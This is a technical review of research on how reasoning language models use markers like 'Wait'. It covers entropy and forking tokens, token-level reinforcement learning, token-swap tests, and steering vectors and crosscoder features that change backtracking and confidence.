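Part of this disagreement may come from labeling. Yauw and colleagues don't make clear whether they name a state after the token the model has just read or the one it is about to write. The state between a full stop and "So" could have either label. Models may also store information about the preceding text at punctuation marks, so punctuation deserves separate attention.

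To see whether the same peaks recur, Yauw and colleagues sampled three traces per mathematics problem. They divided the number of peaks common to all three by the number found in any of them. The average was 0.23 for the 7B model, 0.28 for the 14B model and 0.09 for the Llama model. They conclude that results from a single trace, including those of Qian and colleagues, can't identify particular tokens as important. That is fair, although they compare peaks by token position, and two different texts rarely have the same word at the same position. Peaks recurred most often at the first token, which was "First", "Okay" or a line break depending on the model. Each model opened nearly all its traces with the same token, so a peak there has little to do with the reasoning on a particular problem.

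This study's counts also allow a comparison of accuracy on problems with and without peaks. The table shows how many mathematics problems the two Qwen models solved in all three samples.

| Model | At least one peak in the three traces | No peak in any trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 101 of 128 (79%) | 58 of 72 (81%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 89 of 94 (95%) | 99 of 106 (93%) |

The models did equally well on problems with and without peaks, except that the Llama model had only four problems without peaks, too few to compare. This result gives no support to the idea that peaks help. It doesn't rule out a role for them on harder problems, because these problems were easy and a different bandwidth would have found more peaks.

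Yauw and colleagues report that "genuine" solutions have fewer peaks than "lucky" ones. But they call a problem genuine only if at least one peak recurs in all three traces. Under that definition, the 14B model's genuine group must have had more peaks than its lucky group, because 99 of the model's 120 lucky problems had none.

They also looked for signs that the model does more computation at peaks. They passed the hidden state at every layer through the output head and recorded the layer at which the prediction settled. In mathematics, 77% to 85% of peak tokens settled only in the last 15% of layers. But across all models and areas, 46% to 76% of all tokens did the same, so late settling barely distinguishes peaks from other tokens.

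Kim and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B-Base with a version fine-tuned on traces that often express doubt, using a single problem from AIME 2024. Both models started down a wrong path. The fine-tuned model recovered and its HSIC values stayed high, while the base model's values fell to nearly zero. However, the base model had also got stuck repeating the same few sentences, well past "Step 240". This repetition alone could explain the fall, even if expressing doubt had no effect.

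HSIC tended to rise at words like "Wait", but not always. It was high in phrases that questioned or checked earlier work, such as "Wait, let me check", and didn't rise at a "Hmm" with no such check. Kim and colleagues conclude that "Wait" is a surface sign of expressed uncertainty. The observation comes from one problem, so it can't establish that, but it suggests looking at the whole phrase and not just the state that produces its first word.

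### Running a layer twice

Measurements like these can't show whether a model uses the information at a peak. Qian and colleagues therefore also tried interventions. They blocked the words they had found at peaks, which lowered accuracy, and they added such words to make the model continue. A third intervention, representation recycling, acts on the hidden states themselves. Normally, the output $h_\ell$ of layer $\ell$ goes straight to the next layer. With recycling, it first goes through the same layer again:

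$$h'_\ell = \text{TF}_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $\text{TF}_\ell$ stands for everything the layer does. The next layer then receives $h'_\ell$.

Qian and colleagues applied this method to one middle or late layer in the 7B Qwen and 8B Llama models. Accuracy rose on all three mathematics benchmarks they tried, with a relative gain of 20% for the Llama model on AIME 2024. That test has only 30 problems, so even if the model had solved half of them before, a 20% gain would mean three more correct answers. The result also comes from a single run without random sampling.

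Recycling doesn't directly test the peaks, because finding a peak requires the correct answer, which isn't available while the model is solving a new problem. Qian and colleagues instead triggered recycling whenever the model wrote a word from their list, whether or not HSIC was high at that point. If the word has to appear first, the state that goes through the layer twice is presumably the one at the marker position, one step after the state they measured. They also didn't compare recycling at these words with recycling at other words, so the extra pass might help just as much after any common token.

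## Markers as points where the text can branch

The hidden state just before a marker also determines how likely every other next token was. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can therefore measure how open the choice was, without knowing the correct answer. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log_2 p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. If five tokens are equally likely, $H_t = \log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. Suppose instead that "wait" has a probability of 0.88, the average that researchers measured in an experiment on blocking the word, and that four other tokens have 0.03 each. Then

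$$H_t = 0.88 \times 0.184 + 4 \times 0.03 \times 5.06 \approx 0.77 \text{ bits}$$

The text can still branch here, but nearly nine samples in ten will take the same branch.

Entropy is a property of a position in the text rather than of the word generated there, so "wait" can be one of several plausible options in one place and nearly certain in another. An average probability can't distinguish these cases. In Hwang and colleagues' incorrect traces, "Wait" had an average probability of about 26% at paragraph breaks. It might have had that probability at every break, or it might have been nearly certain at a quarter of them and nearly impossible at the rest. Entropy would be fairly high in the first case and could be close to zero in the second.

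### Forks that change the answer

The term "forking token" originally meant something stricter than a high-entropy token. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used it for a token where writing a likely alternative instead would lead to a very different outcome. They studied GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that predates reasoning models. They recorded the response the model gave when it always chose the most likely token. Then they went back to each position, forced every alternative with at least a 5% chance, and sampled 30 continuations from each.

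Let $o_{t,w}$ be the distribution of final answers after the model writes token $w$ at position $t$. The distribution before the choice is the weighted average

$$o_t = \sum_w p_t(w)\,o_{t,w}$$

A fork is a position where $o_{t,w}$ depends heavily on $w$, or where $o_t$ changes abruptly from one position to the next. Forks can occur where entropy is low. Suppose "So" has a 95% chance of being chosen and leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while "But" has a 5% chance and leads to it 10% of the time. The entropy is only 0.29 bits, but the choice changes the chance of a right answer by 80 percentage points. If two tokens each have a 50% chance and both lead to the right answer 60% of the time, the entropy is a full bit, but the choice doesn't affect the chance of a right answer.

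Many of the forks were at content words. In one question about an actress, the right answer was the most likely until the model wrote "Mia", the first name of the wrong actress, after which it almost always gave the wrong one. Others were in odder places. The answer to one grade-school mathematics problem depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". Abrupt changes occurred in 27% of the grade-school problems, 43% of the questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and none of the coin-flip puzzles, though each figure comes from only about 30 questions.

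Some smaller jumps in such data are sampling noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) drew up to 1,000 continuations per alternative and found that the answer distribution mostly stays flat or drifts slowly, with sharp changes at a few positions. They included a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but resampled it from only one position per sentence, so their data can't separate the effect of an opening "Wait" from the effect of the words after it.

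### Which words come at uncertain positions

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used "forking token" more loosely, for any token the model chose at a point of high entropy, whether or not the choice changed the answer. They had the reasoning model Qwen3-8B solve AIME problems and collected more than a million tokens. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, which they used as the threshold for forking tokens.

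They then ranked the words that occurred more than 100 times by average entropy. The top 100 included "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "because", as well as words that introduce assumptions, such as "suppose" and "assume". Word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas ranked lowest. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found the same pattern, with "since", "therefore" and "thus" among the high-entropy words.

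An average doesn't show how many individual uses of "wait" were uncertain. Wang and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithm, but machine-learning software normally uses the natural logarithm, which would put the threshold at 0.97 bits. In that case, the "wait" with a probability of 0.88 would not be a forking token.

Counting the words that appear at uncertain positions turns up more ordinary words than ranking words by average entropy. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) looked for spikes of uncertainty in two distilled reasoning models. The most frequent words at those spikes included "so", "but" and "maybe", as well as "the", "that" and "for". Uncertainty about whether to write "the" need not mean uncertainty about how to solve the problem.

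Wang and colleagues tested forking tokens by changing the sampling temperature $T$. The model divides each candidate token's score by $T$ before converting the scores to probabilities, so raising $T$ makes the probabilities more equal. Lowering the temperature only at forking tokens reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it only at the other tokens. Raising it moderately at forking tokens improved AIME scores, while raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense.

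Much of this follows from arithmetic. If one token has a 99% chance and another has 1%, halving the temperature changes the chances to 99.99% and 0.01%, which makes almost no difference to the text. Doubling it raises the unlikely token's chance to about 9%, and errors at that rate across most of a trace would ruin it. The drop at forking tokens is more informative because it suggests that the model benefits from varied choices there. But a low temperature can also trap a model in loops, and the test doesn't distinguish changes of plan from changes of wording.

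### Reinforcement learning on a fifth of the tokens

Wang and colleagues' best-known result comes from updating the model during training with only the 20% of tokens that had the highest entropy in each batch, instead of giving every token in a response the same advantage. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Average, all tokens | Average, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Change in response length |
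|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 25.4% | 26.3% | +37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% | +61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 45.6% | 56.7% | +24% |

Training on the other 80% of tokens made the 8B model substantially worse than training on all of them. Wang and colleagues report this result only as a curve, without final scores. They conclude that high-entropy tokens account for nearly all of the improvement from reinforcement learning, perhaps because they let the model explore.

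The low-entropy tokens contribute so little for a simpler reason. When the model draws a token it gave probability $p$, the update to that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. A token with a 99.9% chance therefore produces almost no update, even if it is an essential digit in the calculation. This explains why leaving such tokens out does little harm, but not why it helped the larger models.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) adds a needed control to the original experiment by training on a random 20% of tokens. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 34.4% with all tokens, 34.4% with the high-entropy 20% and 33.7% with the random 20%. The random 20% did better on AIME (8.1% against 1.8%) and worse on MATH (70.9% against 74.4%). So matching full training with a fifth of the tokens doesn't by itself show that those tokens are special. However, these scores are far below those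 of Qwen3-32B, and the control's result may not hold for the larger models, where the gains were biggest.

The advantage also seems to depend on the type of problem. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) reproduced it on AIME 2024, but on problems with images, training on the top 10% or 20% was worse than training on all tokens and barely better than training on a random selection.

"Wait" can make up only a small part of the top fifth of tokens by entropy. Kou and colleagues found a median rate of about 4 uses per 1,000 tokens in models that write the word. At that rate, "wait" would account for only about 2% of the high-entropy tokens even if every use were among them. The training result is about uncertain tokens in general, and nobody has repeated it with the markers alone.

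### Uncertainty and planning

If high-entropy tokens decide the direction of the reasoning, many of them should occur in phrases that set out a plan. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, identified such phrases automatically. They collected sequences of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped them by meaning, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. The phrases included "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that". They called every token in these phrases a planning token.

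More than half of the planning tokens were in the top 30% by entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues think many of the others reflect different ways to word a sentence or carry out a calculation.

The second figure is low partly because planning tokens are rare. Suppose they make up 3% of a trace, and 60% of them have high entropy, compared with 30% of all tokens. They would then be 6% of the high-entropy tokens, twice the share expected if entropy were unrelated to planning. Entropy can help locate planning phrases, but most high-entropy tokens will be something else.

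The definition also fits markers badly. A "Wait" or "However" counts as planning only if it belongs to one of the recurring phrases, so the 90% may include markers that introduce a new plan. But the word "that" counts as planning when it ends the phrase "we can use the fact that".

Wang, Xu and colleagues also gave planning tokens extra credit during reinforcement learning. With this change, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 89.0% on MATH-500, compared with 83.0% after ordinary training, while the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were mixed. The researchers didn't test the effect of giving the same extra credit to an equal number of high-entropy tokens.

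Researchers can also test entropy by restarting the text at the most uncertain tokens and checking whether more problems get solved. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found that the four highest-entropy tokens in a trace often lie close together. Choosing restart points at least 10% of the trace apart raised the pass rate from 12.0% to 15.3%. Choosing them by the entropy of whole sentences did better still, which suggests that a single word's uncertainty is a poor guide to where the reasoning could change course.

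High entropy doesn't indicate whether a choice will turn out well. *STRIDE* (2026) compared correct and incorrect traces and found that the high-entropy words that appeared in both were about equally common in each.

### Swapping one token

A more direct test is to change a token and see what happens to the answer. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, did this with 500 traces from Qwen2.5-7B-Base. The test has three steps:

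1. Take a trace that reaches the right answer and replace one token with the model's second most likely choice at that position.
2. Let the model write the rest, always choosing the likeliest token.
3. Check whether the answer is now wrong. If so, the original token counts as outcome-changing.

Li, Kang and colleagues then ranked all the tokens in each trace by entropy and by two other scores, and checked how many outcome-changing tokens were near the top. One score measures how far the model's prediction of the final answer shifts when a token is masked. The other estimates a similar effect from gradients, which takes much less computation. Both scores ranked substantially more of the outcome-changing tokens near the top than entropy did, at every cutoff they tried. They report this result only in a chart.

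The test puts entropy at a disadvantage because it substitutes the model's second-choice token, however unlikely that token was. Suppose the model gives the 4 in "5 × 4 = 20" a probability of 99.9%. Replacing it with a 3 may well ruin the answer, so the test counts the 4 as outcome-changing, even though the model would write the 3 only once in a thousand samples. A token is a real fork only if the model might have written something else, which entropy measures, and the answer depends on that token, which the test measures.

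The test also provides little evidence about "wait". Qwen2.5-7B-Base probably seldom writes the word, since Kou and colleagues found that related Qwen2.5 base models rarely do. And because the test starts from correct traces, it can't identify a token that would have corrected a wrong one, which is what "wait" is supposed to do.

Li, Kang and colleagues adapted the test from *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025). Ruan and colleagues called a token critical only if replacing it with the second most likely choice and replacing it with the third both led to a wrong answer. Under 12% of tokens in correct solutions to grade-school problems met this standard. In one example, the answer stayed correct when "determine" replaced "calculate" but became wrong when "break" replaced "consider". Ruan and colleagues then fine-tuned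 five models on the critical tokens alone. Average accuracy was 1.4 to 5.0 points higher than after fine-tuning on the same number of high-entropy tokens. Training on the high-entropy tokens beat ordinary fine-tuning in only two of the five models.

When a model is given information about how an attempt turns out, the probabilities of markers tend to change more than those of digits. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) added such information to the prompt and recomputed the probability of every token in 400 existing traces. The tokens whose probabilities most often shifted strongly included "The", "But", "So" and "Wait", while the probabilities of digits mostly stayed the same. The preceding text largely determines the digits in a calculation, but it leaves open whether the model continues or turns back. Even so, the probabilities of the most common words usually did not shift strongly.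 With one of the prompts, the probability shifted strongly for about 12,000 uses of "The" and hardly at all for 71,000.

### Choosing the first word of each step

Ling and colleagues tested markers more directly by controlling the first token after each paragraph break. In one experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model chose this token and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the rest of the step. The larger model most often chose "So" (12% of its choices) and "Wait" (9%). It supplied only 2.9% of the text, yet average accuracy rose by 6.2%.

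This shows that the opening word can affect the answer. But the larger model read the whole trace before each choice, so its "Wait" could signal that something had gone wrong as well as set a direction. A "Wait" that was not based on the trace might have helped the smaller model less.

Ling and colleagues also tried choosing the opener at random from eight words: "The", "Thus", "Therefore", "So", "Then", "Let", "Wait" and "Alternatively". Across four benchmarks, this lowered average accuracy by 3.0 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4.3 points in the 7B model. This loss is small given that the experiment overrode the model's choice at every step, which suggests that the models can usually recover from an ill-fitting opener.

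By contrast, choosing openers with the search method's two predictors raised accuracy by 4.0 points in the smaller model and 3.5 in the larger, and made the traces about 22% shorter. On OlympiadBench, a harder benchmark, the method halved trace length but raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, so the choice of openers affected length much more clearly than correctness.

Ling and colleagues had other models label reasoning steps by function. "Wait" opened a reflection more than 90% of the time, and "Alternatively" opened a new approach more than 95% of the time. "Thus" was split almost equally between ordinary statements and summaries. The researchers conclude that these words act as control signals that select a mode of thinking.

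The percentages probably overstate the connection, because the labelling model was given the opener along with the rest of the step. A restatement such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1." looks like reflection mainly because of its first word. Removing the opener before labelling would show how much the rest of the step differs. The reasoning model also generated the openers itself, and it may have been about to check its work whichever word it used. Forcing different openers at the same point and labelling the rest of the step would test whether the opener itself affects what follows.

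### What a branch can change

Choices in the 20-bit trace can have very different consequences. After "20 bits.", the model might give "So" and "Thus" similar probabilities and write the same sentence after either one. The entropy would be high, but the choice would affect only the wording.

The choice between "Wait" and "Therefore" is more likely to change what the next sentence is about. The model might check the result after "Wait" and state a conclusion after "Therefore". The answer can stay the same, as it did after the first "Wait" in the trace.

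A token affects the final answer only if choosing a different one would lead to a different answer. This happened at sentence 13, where the decisive choice was between ordinary content words.

The choice of marker is often uncertain, and it coincides with a change in what the next sentence does. The evidence that markers change answers is weaker. It comes mainly from Ling and colleagues' experiments, which altered the openers throughout a trace and mixed "Wait" with words like "The" and "Let", so it doesn't show how much any single "Wait" contributed.

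## Internal states that lead a model to backtrack

The model computes the probability of "Wait" from the hidden state at the preceding token. A full stop that leads to "Wait" must therefore have a different hidden state from a full stop that leads to "So". Several groups have looked for that difference and added it to the model's hidden states, which usually makes the model backtrack more often. It is harder to establish whether the model relies on the same difference without this intervention.

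### How to compute a steering vector

The usual method is a difference of means. Researchers collect hidden states from one layer, some from positions that lead to backtracking and some from elsewhere, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} h_i - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j$$

where $B$ is the set of positions that lead to backtracking and $N$ is the comparison set. If hidden states had only two entries, and the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), then $v$ would be (2, 0). The second entry drops out because it is the same in both groups. To steer the model, researchers add the vector to its hidden states while it writes:

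$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards backtracking and a negative one pushes it away.

The vector $v$ captures every average difference between the two groups, relevant or not, so what it encodes depends heavily on the comparison set. For example, if a model mostly backtracks after stating an answer, $v$ will partly encode that the model has just stated an answer.

### A direction from the preceding sentence

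Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, computed such vectors for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The model wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. The researchers then took hidden states from various distances before those sentences and measured how much each resulting vector raised the share of "wait" and "hmm" in new traces.

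The best vectors came from layer 10 of 32, at 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, and worked better than vectors from the backtracking sentence. This window usually covers the beginning of the previous sentence. In the 20-bit trace, that would be roughly the first few words of "5 digits would be 5×4=20 bits", before the model had finished stating the result it would backtrack from.

The researchers also fed the same traces to the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a vector from its hidden states. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The base model's vector induced backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did, but neither vector induced it in the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a direction that already existed in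 the base model.

The first half of that conclusion is less surprising than it sounds, because both models process the same text, and text that comes before backtracking probably differs from other text in ways that any competent language model would represent. The more interesting result is that adding the base model's version of this difference changes the reasoning model's behavior. The base model's lack of response is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test counted only "wait" and "hmm" and would have missed doubts expressed in other words.

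Later layers must turn the vector into higher scores for "wait" and "but", because it didn't raise the score of either word when Ward and colleagues passed it through the output head. Vectors from later layers of the reasoning model did raise these scores directly, but were less effective for steering.

### Random noise also raises "wait"

Ward and colleagues compared their vector with several other disturbances, such as enlarging the hidden state or adding a vector from ordinary deductive steps. Their vector had by far the largest effect. But random noise also noticeably raised the share of "Wait", and the resulting text stayed coherent and seemed to backtrack more.

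Noise may cause small errors that the model then backtracks to correct. Or any unusual hidden state might lower the model's confidence in its next step. Ward and colleagues didn't test either explanation. In both cases, some of a steering vector's effect could come from disturbing the hidden state and not from the vector's direction.

Even without steering, most hidden states in an ordinary trace had a positive component along this direction, and its size didn't clearly predict backtracking. The model sometimes backtracked when the component was absent and sometimes carried on when it was present. The researchers suspect that the direction is one of several signals the model combines, which might also explain why adding small amounts of the vector had little effect.

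Counting the word "wait" is also an imperfect way to measure backtracking. When the model wasn't steered, GPT-4o classified 63% of the cases where "wait" appeared as backtracking. At the highest steering strength, that fell to 48%. The researchers' own reading gave a higher figure, about 83%, and they found that GPT-4o sometimes labelled real backtracking as something else. Still, the drop suggests that strong steering increases the use of "wait" more than it increases backtracking.

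### Features that raise or lower the probability of "wait"

A difference of means produces a single direction, even if several separate processes lead to "wait". Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, used a crosscoder to look for those processes in the same reasoning model. A crosscoder is a small network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

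$$h \approx b + \sum_k f_k v_k$$

Each direction $v_k$ is a feature, $f_k$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. Training keeps most activations at zero, which is meant to make each feature correspond to something recognisable. This crosscoder learned 32,768 features from the states of the base and reasoning models together, taken after layer 15.

To find the relevant features, Troitskii and colleagues cut 620 traces just before the first "wait", so that they measured features at the position where the model produces that word. They then estimated how much the probability of "wait" would change if they set each feature to zero. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

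The first group of features was mostly active on words like "wait" and "But". Many of them produced loops such as "WaitWait" when strengthened, and weakening them made the word disappear. They seem to control the word itself, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these features trigger any particular kind of reasoning.

The features that lowered the probability of "wait" were more varied. Some were active when the model was wrapping up, for example on a final answer, and others when it was starting again from an earlier point. Strengthening or weakening individual features on one prompt, about three primes that add up to 100, made the model return to its first approach, repeat that it didn't know, bring up unrelated facts, or move to a conclusion. One feature made the model conclude when adjusted in one direction and try again when adjusted in the other.

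A feature can make "wait" less likely and still lead the model to backtrack, for example with a phrase like "Let me get back to the main point."

Troitskii and colleagues also tested four features on 100 problems from MATH-500, steering only the first 100 tokens of the continuation. The model solved 81 of the problems without steering.

| Feature | Natural effect on "wait" | Accuracy with steering | Median change in length |
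|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | lowers it | 84% | +28% |
| 744 | lowers it | 81% | +39% |
| 25929 | lowers it | 79% | +21% |
| 31748 | raises it | 61% | +45% |

With 100 problems, differences of two or three points are probably noise, but the fall to 61% is not. All four features made responses longer, and none clearly improved accuracy.

These interventions were very strong, with an added vector one and a half times as long as the hidden state, which may be why some outputs fell into loops. Strengthening the features that naturally promote "wait" even delayed the word's first appearance slightly, which the researchers attribute to steering too hard.

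### The same answer, several times over

A model that backtracks doesn't necessarily change its answer. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied "answer proposals", which are sentences that arrive at an answer when the model could plausibly finish within the next couple of sentences. "Therefore, I think the answer is 20" would count, whereas "Maybe the answer is 20" would not.

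The researchers collected about 9,400 traces from three 32-billion-parameter models answering mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. Another language model identified the proposals, and about 89% of its selections matched the researchers' own. They counted "Wait", "But", "However", "Hmm", "Alternatively", "Maybe" and "Another" as backtracking words.

| Model | Traces with one unique answer | Proposals per trace | Backtracking word after an earlier proposal | Backtracking word after the final proposal |
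|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 84.4% | 10.2 | 60.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.3% | 6.9 | 52.2% | 0.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 5.7 | 61.8% | 1.9% |

On average, 87% of traces contained only one unique answer, and the models made about eight proposals per trace. Traces where the answer changed had many more proposals, which raised the number per trace. But even in traces with a single answer, models proposed it five to nine times, depending on the model. Most backtracking after a proposal therefore led the model back to the answer it already had.

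A proposal counts as final only if no other proposal follows it, so the model will rarely have turned back after one. This makes the contrast between the last two columns less informative than it looks. After 38% to 48% of the earlier proposals, the model carried on without using any of the seven words. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it did so about 60% of the time.

### Confidence and commitment

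Cheng and colleagues suspected that a model stops when it is confident enough. To test this, they stopped the text after each proposal, added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is", and read off the model's expected rating. They then computed two directions:

- The confidence direction is the average state behind high ratings minus the average state behind low ones. It comes from the end of the added question, not from the trace.
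- The commitment direction is the average state at the end of final proposals minus the average at the end of earlier ones.

The next test added or subtracted each direction at the last token of a proposal, where the model predicts the token that follows. The table shows the results for 500 proposals. Changes in the chance of a backtracking word are in percentage points, and changes in confidence are on the 0-to-9 scale. In each pair, the first number is the effect of subtracting the direction and the second is the effect of adding it.

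| Model | Direction | Chance of a backtracking word | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | confidence | +36 / −22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | commitment | +26 / −30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | confidence | +42 / −22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | commitment | +40 / −24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | confidence | +40 / −34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | commitment | +43 / −38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

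The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did, even though Cheng and colleagues built it without using any information about backtracking. The commitment direction, however, barely changed stated confidence. Increases in confidence look small partly because many ratings were already close to 9. The two directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03.

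A natural reading is that confidence comes earlier in the computation and affects the choice of word, while the commitment direction acts close to that choice. The words that the output head links to each direction support this. For Olmo, the confidence direction corresponds to words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The low end of the commitment direction corresponds to "However" and "But", as well as "Therefore", "Thus" and "So". At the high end, the top token is the start of the tag that closes the reasoning. So in Olmo, the commitment direction separates ending the trace from writing almost any marker that continues it, rather than certainty from doubt.

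Cheng and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. The first is that the confidence direction only encodes how far along the model is, since ratings tend to rise as a trace goes on. When they rebuilt the direction from high and low ratings matched by position, it kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. The second is that the confidence direction only encodes whether a backtracking word comes next. They built another direction from the probability of such a word. It steered that probability best but had little effect on stated confidence, so the confidence direction must encode more than the next word.

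### Changing the next word and ending the trace

Making "Wait" less likely doesn't necessarily make the model stop. Cheng and colleagues took proposals where the model had, on average, an 83% to 86% chance of backtracking. Adding the confidence direction at that one position cut the chance by 48 to 71 percentage points. But the share of traces that ended within the next 128 tokens rose by only 11 to 26 points, and in many cases the model carried on with other words.

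The researchers also tried to produce the same effect with text. Appending a confident sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is 20" reduced the chance of a backtracking word by 3 to 31 points, much less than steering did. But it caused a larger increase than steering in the share of traces that soon ended, 16 to 44 points. Apparently, a model's written statement that it has finished can affect stopping more than a change to the state behind its next word. Adding an uncertain sentence to a final proposal increased backtracking less reliably than steering did.

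Cheng and colleagues then applied the confidence direction to every new token after a proposal, using the best strength for each model. For proposals in the middle of a trace, adding the direction shortened the rest of the trace by about 1,320 tokens on average and removed about four further proposals. Subtracting it added about 2,510 tokens and nearly five proposals. Overall accuracy changed by −1.2 to +0.2 points.

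Reducing backtracking had only a small net effect because backtracking corrected some errors and introduced others. On problems where the model had proposed the right answer at some point, 16% to 17% of continuations from a wrong proposal recovered the right answer without steering, compared with 11% to 15% with added confidence. But the added confidence also made two of the three models less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one.

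In practice, nobody knows in advance where a model will propose an answer, so Cheng and colleagues also applied a weaker version of the direction either from the first token or after 5,000 tokens.

| Model | From the start: length | From the start: accuracy | After 5,000 tokens: length | After 5,000 tokens: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | −15.2% | −2.3 points | −7.1% | −0.7 points |
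| Qwen3-32B | −8.4% | −0.4 points | −3.0% | +0.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −20.0% | −1.2 points | −10.4% | −0.7 points |

Only Olmo's loss of 2.3 points was clearly larger than sampling error. Its accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, although that difference alone could be due to chance. The researchers think early confidence does more harm because it makes a model less likely to reconsider the steps that the rest of its solution depends on.

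### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) reached a similar result from a very different starting point. They looked for a direction in a model's internal states that tracks whether its current approach is likely to succeed. They used a guessing game in which a user gives the model a paragraph, asks for a rewrite that meets a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and then replies only with +1 or −1. Once the model has worked out the rule, each new rewrite contains a point where it first satisfies the rule. The value axis is the model's average state after that point minus its average state before it.

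Jiang and colleagues built the axis from 300 such conversations written by Claude and applied it to Qwen3-8B on 455 AIME questions. Traces containing a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually" had lower values on average, and the value dropped sharply just before the phrase. Pushing the model towards low value made more of its traces backtrack, and pushing it towards high value had the opposite effect.

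This axis, like the confidence direction, came from material chosen without regard to backtracking, so it is unlikely that either works merely because it encodes the word "wait". Both are consistent with the idea that a low estimated chance of success makes a model backtrack.

But the axis affects much more than backtracking. On programming problems, high value led to shorter solutions with fewer comments, and low value led to long, rambling comments. Only 35% of the unsteered AIME traces contained any backtracking phrase, which is low for a reasoning model on hard problems. Qwen3-8B may therefore not have been using its long-reasoning mode, and the drop before "Wait" might look different in longer traces.

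### Steering reflection

Two further studies examined reflection directly and measured what it contributes. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took hidden states from the token just before "wait" and compared them with hidden states from the same tokens, often full stops, in places where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. Because the tokens match, the resulting vector can't simply encode a full stop, though it could still encode what the preceding sentence was about.

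They then scaled the intervention by how strongly the direction was already present:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v\, \langle h, v\rangle$$

The term $\langle h, v\rangle$ is larger when $h$ lies further along $v$, and is zero when $h$ has no component in that direction. Weakening the direction in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B shortened responses to MATH-500 by about a third and lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 91.2%. Strengthening it made responses two and a half times as long but raised accuracy only to 93.5%.

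Zhu and colleagues also steered models without reasoning training. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 44.8% to 56.8%, and its responses roughly doubled in length. This seems to conflict with Ward and colleagues' finding that the base model didn't respond to steering, but the two studies used different models, and Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy and length in this test, not the number of "waits". Some of the gain may also come from answers in a more readable format, which can greatly change Qwen2.5 models' scores. The smallest reasoning model scored only 14% on GPQA before steering, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its responses probably had no readable answer.

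In another experiment, without steering, Zhu and colleagues gave the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B the beginning of a reasoning model's trace, up to the point where the reasoning model had reflected. The base model then reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with 0.6% when it wrote its own solution. The preceding text alone made reflection far more likely, but still far less common than in the reasoning model, which reflected almost every time.

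Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, split traces into steps at blank lines and labelled a step as reflection if it contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". They took hidden states from the first token of each step. If that token is "Wait", the state comes after the model has chosen the word, so the direction derived from these states is weaker evidence about what leads up to a marker.

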